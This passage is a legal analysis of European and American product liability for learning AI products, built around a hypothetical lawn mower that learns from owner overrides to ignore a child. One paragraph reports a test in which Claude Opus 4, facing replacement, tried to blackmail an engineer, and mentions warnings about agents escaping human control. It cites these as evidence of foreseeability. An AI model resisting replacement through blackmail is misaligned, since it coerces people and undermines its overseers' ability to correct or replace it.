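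A court could instead compare the mower with competing AI mowers. This avoids the problem of a human baseline, but the first product of its kind has no competitors, and all the manufacturers in an industry can be careless in the same way. Article 7(3) also prevents a claimant from relying only on a rival's better product.

The most useful comparison in Case B is with the same mower without the dangerous learning, because it isolates what the maker chose to add. Izquierdo Grau attributes a version of this idea to Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro, who would find a defect if the maker could have avoided or reduced the unpredictable behavior by adopting a reasonable alternative. This approach is close to the American test.

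### One mower, the whole fleet or the learning rule

Before applying any of these tests, the court has to decide whether to judge the individual mower or the learning rule that all 100,000 mowers share. The mower that hurt the child had become dangerous by the day of the accident. Most of the others might still stop for children, because their owners never overrode them when they stopped for pine cones.

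A court that judges the individual mower will probably find it defective under the EU test. Article 5 gives a right to compensation for damage caused by "a defective product", so the safety of the other mowers is not an obvious defense. Similarly, the patients in the English infected blood case won even though most of the blood supply was clean.

In the US, judging the individual mower suggests a manufacturing defect, for which liability is strict and the cost of a lock does not matter. But a manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. If a damaged memory chip had scrambled the mower's learned settings, that would clearly qualify. A mower that learned exactly as programmed is harder to fit into this category. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that the line between design and manufacturing suits AI badly, but sees a compelling case for treating inadequate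 training data as a manufacturing defect. One could extend this to data collected after the sale by comparing the owner's overrides to bad steel delivered to a factory, though the comparison is imperfect. A factory can inspect and reject its steel, while a mower maker could only set rules in advance for which overrides the machine accepts, and those rules are part of the design.

Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, warns against stretching the category. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) summarizes his argument. An airbag that deploys when its specified physical triggers occur has not departed from its design, even if the passenger is still hurt. AI systems often have broader safety goals, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the maker intended. The maker would then be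 strictly liable for every failure of a safety feature, however well designed, and might have been better off not adding it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". He would ask instead whether the feature performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

Whether this problem arises for the mower depends on how it works. A mower with a fixed stopping threshold is like the airbag with its trigger, while one trained simply to avoid hitting people is closer to Geistfeld's example. His solution seems sound for buyers, who can read a warning and decide whether to accept the remaining risk, but it is less convincing for bystanders like the child. In the child's case, a court would have to ask what the public expects rather than what an informed owner accepted.

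Judging the fleet as a whole leads to a different answer. Buiten suggests that courts should determine an acceptable failure rate for autonomous systems. Suppose mowers that can't learn hurt five children because owners tired of false stops disable the sensor, while mowers that learn hurt three. The maker will say that its learning mowers are safer as a fleet and that no system could do much better. But an average cannot show whether the maker could also have prevented these three injuries. If the €2 limit on learning would have prevented two of them without driving owners to disable the sensor, the mowers were badly designed even though learning made the fleet safer.

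For a design claim, the learning rule is therefore the best thing to judge, because the maker wrote it, it is the same in every mower, and an expert can test it with thousands of simulated overrides. In Europe the family doesn't have to choose between the rule and the mower. Article 7(2)(c) refers to the effect of the learning ability *on the product*, so a court can find that the mower was unsafe on the day of the accident and treat the learning rule as the reason. In Iowa the family would be wise to focus mainly on the rule and add the manufacturing claim in case the judge accepts it.

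### Treating a whole series as defective

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a court can find a product defective because of problems in others like it. A part that sealed certain pacemakers could degrade over time, draining the battery and stopping the device without warning. The manufacturer advised doctors to consider replacing them, and two German patients had theirs surgically replaced. Their health insurer then sued for the cost. No expert had examined the old pacemakers, so nobody could show that either was faulty.

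The court held that the insurer did not have to prove that the individual device was defective. If products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a judge may classify all of them as defective. The risk of failure was 17 to 20 times the normal level, according to the law firm Michelmores. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued that waiting for each device to hurt someone would defeat the preventive purpose of safety law. The court counted the cost of replacing the pacemakers as damage, but it sent the case of a group of defibrillators with a faulty switch back to the German courts. The manufacturer had only recommended deactivating the switch, so those courts had to decide whether surgery was necessary (Hunton & Williams, 2015).

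Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling extends. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, read it as a rule only for vulnerable users and products with an unusually high potential for damage. Global Compliance News suggested that the same arguments could apply to many products. The judgment supports West, since the passage reproduced in *Don't skip a beat* relies on the "abnormal potential for damage" of such devices. Recital 30 of the revised Directive now adopts the rule, giving life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that justify especially high expectations. It also requires another product in the series to have been "already proven to be defective", which sounds stricter than the court's "potential defect". The family should not count on the ruling. A mower has dangerous blades, but its owner can switch it off, which a patient can't do with a pacemaker.

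If the ruling did cover mowers, it would fit Case B only in part. Each pacemaker left the factory with a seal that might degrade, and each mower left with a learning rule that might make it dangerous. But a pacemaker's seal degraded without the patient doing anything, whereas a mower's learning depends on its owner. Proof that a mower in Munich has learned to ignore small objects shows that the rule allows this, but not that a mower in Hamburg, whose owner has never overridden it, has learned the same thing.

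So the "potential defect" that the mowers share has to be the learning rule, and a court that finds the rule unsafe does not need *Boston Scientific* to extend that finding to every mower. The ruling would help the family most if the owner had reset the mower after the accident and erased what it had learned. The family could then use other mowers from the series to establish the defect, but it would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, and the differences between gardens would make that harder.

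An update that changes every mower in the same way, as in Case A, fits the ruling much better. The relevant series would be the mowers running the version of 10 May 2028. A mower that never installed that version would be outside the series, even if it left the factory on the same day as the mower that injured the child.

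## Deciding whether the change was foreseeable

A maker whose product has learned dangerous behavior will usually argue that nobody could have foreseen it. In the United States, that argument can defeat a negligence claim and most design-defect claims. It is much weaker in the EU, where a claimant does not have to prove that the maker could have foreseen the injury. Foreseeability matters there mainly when a court decides which uses the maker should have planned for.

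### Where foreseeability matters

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) identifies three points at which foreseeability can decide an American negligence case. The judge first decides whether the company owed the injured person a duty of care. The jury then decides whether the company was careless, by weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm it should have foreseen against the precautions it could have taken. Finally, the jury decides whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness, a requirement called proximate cause. The usual test is whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk.

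Duty is rarely hard to establish for a machine like the mower. New York's highest court held in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) that a car maker could owe a duty to people other than its direct buyer if its carelessness would foreseeably injure them, and a child living next to a machine with blades is an obvious example. Duty is harder to establish for a software agent that does many different jobs. Courts in a few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. Most others do, and they usually ask whether the particular plaintiff's injury or risk was foreseeable, so a judge who finds the accident too strange can end the case before a jury hears it.

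Proximate cause is harder to prove when the harm is of an unexpected kind. If the less cautious mower had cut through a cable and started a fire, the maker could argue that a fire has little to do with the risk of hitting people.

Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement limits design claims to foreseeable risks. According to the drafters' comments, courts should treat a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A mower company that never simulated a summer of overrides therefore can't use its ignorance as a defense.

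Makers also have to expect some misuse. In the US, they generally escape liability for misuse and alterations they could not reasonably have foreseen, as Mukherjee and Chang note. The European Union's revised Directive is more detailed. Under Article 7(2)(b), courts must consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of a product, which according to the preamble includes lapses of concentration and the predictable behavior of children. Article 7(2)(d) adds the foreseeable effects of other products, such as a smart-home system that wrongly signals to the mower that the garden is empty. Because the maker provided the override button, it must expect some owners to press it too readily.

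### How broadly to describe the danger

Much of the argument is about wording. Plaintiffs tend to describe the danger in general terms, and defendants describe the exact chain of events. At least three descriptions of Case B are accurate:

- A learning mower may hurt somebody.
- A mower that learns from overrides may stop reacting to small still things, including a child's hand on the grass.
- A mower whose owner overrode it 41 times at pine cones in one October will fail to stop for a child in brown gloves beside the hedge.

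Anyone could foresee the first, but it is too broad to be useful, because it is true of every mower and doesn't suggest anything the maker should have done. The last would excuse almost any accident, because nobody could foresee it. The middle description seems right, because a company that had it in mind would have known to lock the stopping threshold or limit how far learning could move it.

American negligence law mostly supports a description about that broad, at least when the jury is deciding whether the company was careless. Abungu uses an example from the law professor Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers. Herbosch and another legal scholar, Gabriel Weil, would likewise hold AI developers liable if the general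 kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the particular accident was not.

When EU legislators banned certain AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, they had to decide how specifically to describe the outcome a provider must foresee. According to the preamble to the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban extends to systems built for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider doesn't have to foresee any particular image for the ban to apply. Asking whether an outcome is reproducible would also help in injury cases. If an expert can repeatedly make new mowers learn the dangerous habit in a simulated garden, the maker could probably have discovered it the same way before the sale.

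### Whether learning makes harm unforeseeable

Some scholars doubt that foreseeability can work at all as a test for systems that learn. According to Abungu's summary, Yavar Bathaee argues that AI models find patterns no person can visualize and reach solutions no person would think of. If the people who built a system can't predict what it will do, a court can hardly expect a "reasonable person" to. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the law works as long as either the user controls the product or the maker can foresee its uses, and that adaptive AI weakens both that control and that foresight. One of their examples is a contract-drafting program that gradually comes to do financial forecasting as it is used.

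A mower can't switch to a different kind of task. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, uses AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to illustrate the difference between unexpected behavior within a task and behavior outside it. One of AlphaGo's moves was so odd that an expert thought it was a mistake, but it was still a move in a game of Go. If AlphaGo had called in a bomb threat to avoid losing, that would have been unpredictable in an entirely different sense.

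Selbst also discusses a hypothetical from the law professor Ryan Calo. A hybrid car, free to experiment with its fuel efficiency, learns that it performs better if it starts the day with a full battery. It runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the household. Selbst thought this unrealistic for a car programmed only to drive. If it did happen, the manufacturer's defense would again depend on how the events are described. Engineers have long known that an engine running in a closed garage can kill. The car's designers might not have guessed that it would start its own engine, but they let it experiment with that engine and could have ruled out running it indoors.

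Selbst still sees a serious problem, though mainly for people who use AI. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program knows that it will sometimes be wrong but often can't tell when. Courts could then hold the doctor liable for every error, which Selbst doubts they would do, or for none. A maker is in a better position because it can run thousands of tests before the sale, limit what the product learns, or sell a product that doesn't learn.

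The article also assumes that each AI tool has a single purpose. That was reasonable in 2020, but the general-purpose agents of 2026 can cause a much wider range of harm. Selbst suggests that this might even help plaintiffs, since a developer that knows its system could do almost anything will struggle to call any one result unforeseeable.

Abungu replies to Bathaee that developers choose unpredictability. They prefer complex models to simpler ones that people can follow, such as decision trees, because complex models perform better, and they let systems find their own strategies instead of fixing every response. Abungu would therefore have judges accept, at the duty stage, that autonomous agents may foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended), while juries would still examine the details. The argument is persuasive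 for the mower, whose maker could have locked the threshold for €6. It is less persuasive if the simpler model would be more dangerous. If a decision tree recognized fewer children than a neural network, the company was right to choose the network, even though its errors are harder to predict.

Recital 32 of the revised Directive is close to Abungu's position, since it places the risk of unexpected behavior on the manufacturer that designed a product able to develop it. Legislators wrote the recital for situations in which a manufacturer did not expect what its product, such as the mower, learned to do. The family still has to show a defect.

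*The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes questions for courts to ask, including whether unpredictable behavior could lead to serious harm and whether a person can override a bad decision. The mower does badly on both, because its blades can seriously injure someone and it usually works unattended. The answers seem to show more about how careful the maker should have been than about what it could have predicted.

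### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no case in which this defense had succeeded. It cited a failed attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-fare flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

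The California law expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill might exclude evidence about foreseeability, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). The Senate amended the bill in September 2025.

A mower maker in California therefore can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the mower learned on its own to ignore the child. The maker can still call an engineer to testify that no reasonable test would have revealed the behavior. Because the two arguments rest on nearly the same facts, the law limits a company's defense less than it appears to. Its main effect is probably on proximate cause, where a company might otherwise argue that the AI, like an independent person acting unexpectedly, broke the connection between the company's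 carelessness and the injury.

### Plans that record what the maker foresaw

Some makers now write down in advance how their products may change, which gives courts better evidence than hindsight. Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act encourages this for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the time of the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

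The FDA has a similar system for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, its two main parts are the changes the company expects to make and a protocol for making them safely. Suppose a plan lets a company retrain a scan-reading program as long as the program misses no more than 5% of tumors in a fixed test. The company could release a version that misses 4% without applying to the FDA again, but a version that misses 7% would need a new application.

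For the mower, the more important law is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover hazards foreseeable, at the time of supply, from the intended evolution of a machine's self-evolving behavior. The maker will argue that "intended" covers learning to ignore pine cones but not learning to ignore hands. The family will argue that these are the same change. The family's reading is better, because otherwise the assessment would cover only the learning that goes well.

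The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI inside products will not yet apply in March 2027, and the Digital Omnibus narrows them. Under its preamble, AI is a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes features that serve only convenience. The mower's obstacle detection has a safety purpose, but the maker might call the learning feature a convenience because it spares owners needless stops. That label could affect which assessments the mower needs, but it would not make the danger harder to foresee.

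A plan can help either side. Suppose a new mower stops for any stationary object more than 5 centimeters high. Under the maker's 2027 plan, the mower can raise that limit to 12 centimeters as it learns, and the maker's engineers test the whole range with a child-sized dummy lying on the grass.

| What the mower had learned by the accident | The maker's argument | The family's argument |
|---|---|---|
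| To ignore objects up to 11 cm | It foresaw this change and tested it | The tests used a whole dummy and never just a hand |
| To ignore objects up to 25 cm | The limit failed in a way nobody predicted | The maker chose 12 cm as the limit and let the mower pass it |
| To ignore objects up to 25 cm, with no limit in the plan | Nobody expected the threshold to move so far | A company that sells a learning mower has to assess what it may learn |

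Staying within the plan, as in the first row, is good evidence of care, so it matters most in a negligence case. A European court could still find the mower defective if the public was entitled to expect it to stop for a hand. The maker also can no longer argue that the change was unforeseeable, because its own plan describes it. A company could try to write a plan broad enough to cover every change, but it would then need to show that it had tested everything the plan allowed.

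### Published test reports as a warning

Manufacturers can't ignore what others publish. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, including new scientific discoveries. The engineers designing the 2027 mower could have read several accounts of products that learned the wrong thing from users' feedback, including OpenAI's on GPT-4o and Cursor's on its coding model. The 2013 study of the Nest thermostat is closer to Case B.

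An owner's overrides are the same kind of feedback. A court could reasonably find that an expert in learning machines should have seen the parallel by 2027, even if nobody had published a test of a mower.

Reports about stranger behavior give a mower company much less warning. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 was about to be replaced and had access to emails about a fictional engineer's affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of the runs of one version of the test. A business that later gave that model control of its email would struggle to argue that blackmail was unforeseeable, although its lawyers would point out that Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options. Abungu also cites warnings from researchers and a United Nations advisory body about autonomous agents escaping human control. These warnings help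 show that some kind of misbehavior was foreseeable, but they are too general to show a maker what to test.

A test report is the strongest evidence against the developer that ran the test, because that company actually knew the result. A business that builds a product on the model should probably have read the report too. An old report is still relevant after an update because it shows what the developer should have checked before releasing the new version, though it can't show how that version behaves.

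Developers may object that this puts candid companies at a disadvantage, since plaintiffs can't quote a company that publishes nothing. This objection is weaker under the Restatement's comment on reasonable testing, because a company gains little from silence about a danger it should have found anyway.

### The update and the learning mower

In a negligence suit over Case A, the jury would consider what the maker knew or should have known on 10 May 2028. Anything the maker had learned from a year of complaints and usage data would therefore count against it. If the engineers wanted fewer false stops, they meant the mower to stop less often, and the risk to people was obvious. If they were trying to save battery power and accidentally changed the stopping behavior, the family would have to show that an ordinary comparison of the two versions would have revealed the change.

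A claim about the original 2027 design is harder to win. The maker could foresee in 2027 that some future update might go wrong, but so could the maker of any software. The family would need to point to a precaution that made sense at the time, such as a separate safety check that no update could switch off.

In Case B, the maker's claim that it couldn't have foreseen the change is weak if the change came from ordinary overrides. The company knew that owners would press the button when the mower stopped unnecessarily, and it wrote the rule that raised the threshold in response to those presses. A blade injury to someone nearby is the kind of harm the stopping system exists to prevent.

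The maker's argument that it could not have foreseen the change is stronger if a rare combination of conditions caused it. Suppose overrides on a few frosty mornings, with the sun low, taught the mower to disregard anything that cast a long shadow, and this had never happened in thousands of simulated gardens. An Iowa jury might find the danger unforeseeable and reject both the negligence claim and the design claim. In Europe, the family could still win because the mower failed to stop for a child, unless the maker proved the development-risk defense. That defense depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether the maker could have foreseen it.

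## Testing the defense that nobody could have discovered the danger

In most EU countries, the development-risk defense lets the maker of a defective mower avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect. Courts mostly kept this defense narrow under the 1985 Directive. Under the revised directive, if the maker can still update the product, it is unclear what date courts should use to judge whether the defect was discoverable.

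### The most advanced knowledge anyone could reach

Under Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's revised Directive, the defendant has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to recital 52, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company actually knew. A mower maker therefore can't excuse itself by showing that it employed no machine-learning specialists.

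This standard comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The UK's Consumer Protection Act let a maker escape liability if "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence. The court dismissed the case because no British judge had yet misapplied the Act, and the Act required judges to follow the Directive. But it also held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced in any field, not just in the maker's industry, and that the law presumes the maker knows it. If aviation engineers had a technique that would have exposed the mower's flaw, the maker can't defend itself by showing that no mower company used it.

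However, knowledge must have been accessible to defeat the defense. The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in a local Chinese-language journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. But a single scientist's warning in an accessible journal is enough, even if every other expert disagrees.

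In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), Mr Justice Burton of the High Court of Justice thought unpublished research inside a company's laboratory was a better example of inaccessible knowledge. Language is also less of a barrier than it was in 1997. Izquierdo Grau, in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, notes that machine translation makes it harder to plead ignorance of foreign research.

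Burton's example matters for AI because companies do much of the relevant testing privately. If a rival had found the mower's flaw in 2026 and kept the result secret, the maker could probably still use the defense. But the defense should fail if the maker's own engineers had found the flaw, since the maker plainly had access to that knowledge.

### Known dangers that no test can find

A maker may be unable to find a defect because nobody knows that such defects exist, or because the defect is of a known kind but no test can show which items have it. European courts have mostly limited the defense to defects of an unknown kind.

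Germany's Federal Court of Justice took this approach in 1995, after a reusable mineral-water bottle exploded because of a tiny crack. The bottler argued that it could not have detected the crack, but the court rejected the defense because the danger of refillable bottles containing fizzy drinks had long been known. A rare production fault does not count as a development risk merely because the producer could not avoid it.

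The English blood case raised the same issue for 114 people infected with hepatitis C from March 1988 onward. Doctors knew that about one bag of blood in a hundred carried the virus, but routine screening in the UK began only in September 1991. The blood service argued that it could not have discovered the virus in the particular bags that infected the claimants. The High Court of Justice held that once a kind of defect is known, a producer that supplies the product does so at its own risk. The judge, Burton, reasoned that the defense exists to protect innovators from unknown dangers, so it did not cover a risk the blood service already knew about.

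Many lawyers read the German ruling to mean that the defense never covers manufacturing faults. Burton disagreed and thought the defense could cover the first faulty items, before anyone knew that such faults occurred.

Two courts elsewhere had accepted the defense for known dangers. In 1999 an Amsterdam court considered a blood transfusion that carried HIV. The standard test had missed the virus because the donor had been infected too recently. The blood foundation put the risk at one in a million. The court found the blood defective but accepted the defense because a more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening. In 2000 Australian judges accepted a similar defense for oysters carrying hepatitis A, although growers knew that oysters could carry it. The Australian statute refers to "that defect", which makes it easier to argue that the defense depends on whether the defect in the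 individual oyster could have been discovered.

Burton gave these decisions little weight, partly because it was unclear whether anyone had argued the distinction between knowing of a danger and being able to detect it in a particular item. His view is more persuasive, since otherwise a company could knowingly sell products with occasional serious faults and avoid liability because it could not tell which customers would be hurt.

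Many AI errors are like the crack in the bottle. The maker of a scan-reading program knows it will miss some tumors but can't tell which ones. Under Burton's approach, that uncertainty is no defense, although a program that rarely misses a tumor may not be defective in the first place.

### Products that learn the wrong thing

In Case B, the maker will argue that nobody could have known what this mower would learn from this owner. That argument resembles the bottler's. Designers already knew that products can learn the wrong lesson from their users, as the Nest thermostat and Cursor's coding model did. A maker that sells a learning mower anyway takes the risk that some mowers will learn the wrong lesson.

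A better argument for the maker is that this general knowledge is too vague to count. If knowing that "learning machines sometimes learn the wrong thing" were enough, no maker of a learning product could use the defense. As with foreseeability, the danger should be described more specifically than that, but more broadly than the exact accident.

The maker has a better case if the mower learned on frosty mornings to ignore long shadows, a behavior that never appeared in thousands of simulations. But those simulations prove only that the maker's tests missed the danger. Researchers have long known that image-recognition systems can rely on misleading cues, such as lighting or background. An expert for the family would ask whether the simulations included low winter sun, and whether another accessible test would have exposed the problem.

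Izquierdo Grau thinks the defense is a poor fit for products that learn. He argues that a self-driving car's decisions are fairly predictable because they are based on data from its own driving and the rest of its fleet. This seems too optimistic, because engineers can have all that data and still not know what the car will do in a new situation. His stronger argument is that unpredictability is a known feature of AI, so a company that sells an AI product accepts that unpredictability. This is close to Burton's reasoning, but he treats every possible failure as one known danger.

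Izquierdo Grau also quotes two authors who expected the defense to play a key role for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms. The revised Directive doesn't exclude such products from the defense, but recital 32 places the risk of unexpected behavior on the manufacturer, which is a reason to interpret the defense strictly.

### Dangers discovered after the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, only the knowledge available when the maker put the product into circulation matters. The revised Directive refers to knowledge at the time of supply "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". The added words allow two interpretations:

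- **Sale date.** The maker only has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the mower.
- **Control period.** The defect must have remained undiscoverable while the maker controlled the mower, at least until the injury.

Suppose that in Case C a security researcher publishes the first report of the flaw on 4 April 2029. The flaw was already in the mower on 1 March 2027, but nobody could have found it then. The maker can still send updates but sends no fix.

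| Date of injury | Sale-date interpretation | Control-period interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2029, before the report | The defense succeeds | The defense succeeds if the flaw was still undiscoverable |
| 20 August 2029, after the report | The defense succeeds | The defense fails |

The flaw may have been discoverable before the date of the report. If the researcher found it in a weekend with tools that had been on sale since 2025, it was discoverable all along and the defense fails for both injuries. The maker has to show that the discovery depended on something new, such as a previously unknown attack method.

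The best argument for using the sale date is the word "or", which normally introduces an alternative, so a defendant should be able to choose either time. Recital 59 uses "or" in the same way. Legislators also worded the rule on defects differently. Article 7(2)(e) expressly moves the relevant time to the end of control "where the manufacturer retains control", and they could have used the same words for the defense.

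However, recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The sale-date interpretation also leaves the added words with little purpose. Knowledge rarely disappears, so if nobody could discover a flaw during years of control, nobody could have discovered it on the day of sale either. The added words would then matter only for defects that arose later, for example through an update.

The control-period interpretation also fits better with the rest of the revised Directive, which, as Wagner notes, moves the time for judging a product from the sale to the end of the maker's control. The exclusions in Article 11(2) don't limit this defense, so if only the sale date counted, a maker could read the report in April, leave the mower unpatched and still avoid paying for the injury in August, which would greatly weaken the rule on missing updates.

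Courts should therefore prefer the control-period interpretation, which would also bring EU law close to South Korea's rule. Izquierdo Grau, who wrote about similar wording in the Commission's 2022 proposal, concludes that a maker can't use the defense at all while it controls the product. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the text, which expressly allows a defense based on knowledge during that period.

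The control-period interpretation should be limited to knowledge available by the date of injury. Otherwise, if the maker kept control until 2034, a very literal reading of recital 52 would let the April report defeat the defense for the February injury too, even though the maker could not have acted in February on a danger nobody could yet discover.

If the mower injured a child on 5 April, the day after the report, the maker would lose the defense even though it had almost no time to send a fix. The defense depends on whether anyone could discover the defect, not on how quickly the maker could repair it.

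The family injured in August should also prepare for a court that judges whether the danger was discoverable as of the sale date. It can argue that the relevant defect was the missing fix, which the maker could have identified as soon as the report appeared. The maker will reply that the missing fix is just the original flaw described differently. Article 11(2)(c) gives the family's argument some support because it treats a lack of updates as a possible cause of a defect in its own right.

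The sale date makes even less sense in Case A, because the bad software did not exist in March 2027. The earliest sensible date is 10 May 2028, when the maker sent the update. The defense fails if comparing the new version with the old one would have revealed the shorter stopping distance.

The older law gives the maker a stronger defense. If the mower in Case C had been sold on 1 December 2026, the 1985 Directive would apply and the April report would not affect the defense, even for the August injury. The family would probably have to prove negligence. The same is true in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act still applies.

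### Countries that limit or reject the defense

Under the 1985 Directive, member states could make companies liable even for undiscoverable defects. Burton noted that Luxembourg and Finland had removed the defense altogether. Izquierdo Grau lists narrower exceptions for medicines and food in Spain, and for blood products and pharmaceuticals in France and Germany.

The Commission's 2022 proposal would have ended these exceptions, but the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, pushed to allow them. Article 18 of the revised Directive treats old and new exceptions differently.

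| | Existing exception | New or amended exception |
|---|---|---|
| Products it can cover | Any that it already covers | Specific categories only |
| Justification required | None | A public interest, such as health or security, and proportionate means |
| Procedure | Notify the Commission by 9 December 2026 | Notify the Commission of the proposal, then wait up to six months for its opinion |

The Commission's opinion on a new exception is not binding. In early December 2026 it was still unclear which states had notified the exceptions they wanted to keep. Luxembourg and Finland would lose the most by missing the deadline, because a state that misses it can apparently create new exceptions only for specific categories of products. Germany's rules for medicines are probably safer, because they date from a 1976 statute and Article 2(4)(c) separately preserves rights under special liability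 systems that existed on 30 July 1985.

If Finland keeps its exception, a mower maker sued under Finnish law can't use the defense. Spain's exception covers only food and medicine, so it wouldn't affect the mower. A state could also create a new exception, for example for machines that learn after sale. If it notified the Commission on 9 December 2026, it might have to wait until 9 June 2027 to adopt the measure, more than three months after the company started selling the mower.

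Izquierdo Grau warns that makers of AI products could use the defense in some countries but not in others. This would complicate insurance for a company that sells the same mower across the EU, although drug companies have dealt with similar differences for decades.

Some countries outside the EU have also rejected the defense. *Product Liability in an Age of Development Risks* examines South Africa's decision to leave the defense out of its Consumer Protection Act of 2008.

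### Unknowable dangers in American law

American courts have mostly moved toward protecting makers from liability for unknowable dangers. New Jersey's Supreme Court initially went the other way in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982). Workers exposed to asbestos, and the families of some who had died, sued the manufacturers for failing to warn of the danger. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of it at the time. The court held that this was no defense to a strict liability claim. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, and that a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would be expensive and confusing.

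Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle*, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. A girl's teeth had turned gray after she took an antibiotic as a small child. The court held that a drug company is not liable for failing to warn of a danger it could not have known about, but the company must prove that the information was not reasonably available. The girl was still taking the drug when the company learned of the problem, and the court held that a company may also have to warn of a danger it learns about after a sale.

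California followed in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), a suit by a man exposed to asbestos at a naval shipyard. The state's Supreme Court let manufacturers present evidence that the danger was neither known nor knowable when they sold the product. The court feared that manufacturers would otherwise become insurers of everyone who used their products.

In *Vassallo v. Baxter* (1998), a case about injuries from silicone breast implants, the highest court of Massachusetts abandoned a rule under which courts judged warnings with hindsight. Under the new rule, a manufacturer has to warn only of risks that were reasonably foreseeable or that reasonable testing would have revealed. The plaintiff still won because the jury had also found the manufacturer negligent.

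Hawaii's Supreme Court disagreed in 1987, holding in another asbestos case that what a manufacturer knew or could have known is irrelevant to strict liability. But the Third Restatement adopted the majority approach for designs and warnings, and under its comments the plaintiff must generally prove that a danger was knowable.

A maker can therefore avoid liability for an unknowable design danger more easily in most states than in the EU. American courts usually ask what reasonable testing or an expert in the field would have revealed, while the EU test is whether anyone could have found the danger using the most advanced accessible knowledge. But American liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a hidden crack in one mower's blade, whereas Burton would allow for a defense if nobody knew that such cracks could occur.

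In Iowa, the child injured in February 2029 would therefore probably have no claim, while the child injured in August could still rely on the duty to warn after sale.

### Arguments over keeping the defense

The European Commission's first draft, in 1976, would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. In 1979 an advisory committee of the European Community objected that insurance against such risks would be expensive and that the rule could discourage innovation. The Commission replied that excluding such risks would make the consumer "bear the risk of the unknown". According to Wagner, the defense was one of several limits that industry received in the final compromise in return for accepting a law described as strict liability.

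The best reason to keep the defense is that undiscoverable dangers are hard to insure. Suppose an undiscoverable flaw in the 100,000 mowers eventually injures three children, with a loss of €300,000 each. The total is €900,000, or €9 per mower, which the maker could easily add to the price. If the same flaw injured 300 children, the total would be €90 million, or €900 per mower. An insurer in 2027 has no experience to help it judge which outcome is more likely, so it might charge a very high premium or refuse to cover the risk. It also seems unfair to blame a company for a danger that the best scientists in the world could not have found.

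But the injured child is even less able than the maker to predict the danger or insure against it, and gets no benefit from the mower. The defense leaves the child's family to bear the losses from an experiment that benefits the company and its customers. Roger Traynor, a California judge whose opinions shaped modern product liability, argued in 1944 that manufacturers should bear such losses even when they are not at fault, because they can insure against them and spread the cost among all buyers. His argument is weakest for the €900 mower, although a loss that large would also devastate 300 families.

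The drug thalidomide was sold in Germany from 1957 and prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born with malformations, according to Izquierdo Grau, who sees the defense as a way of limiting drug companies' liability after the scandal. Germany, however, responded with a 1976 medicines law that made drug companies liable even for dangers that nobody could have discovered.

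Critics also fear that makers of products that learn will present ordinary design failures as unpredictable behavior. The strict standard limits this risk but doesn't remove it, because the child's family may have to pay for experts to answer the maker's evidence about the limits of science. The defense is easiest to justify when the injury happened before anyone could have discovered the flaw. Once a report has appeared and the maker can send a fix, the difficulty of insuring unknown risks and the unfairness of blaming the maker are not good reasons to make the family pay.

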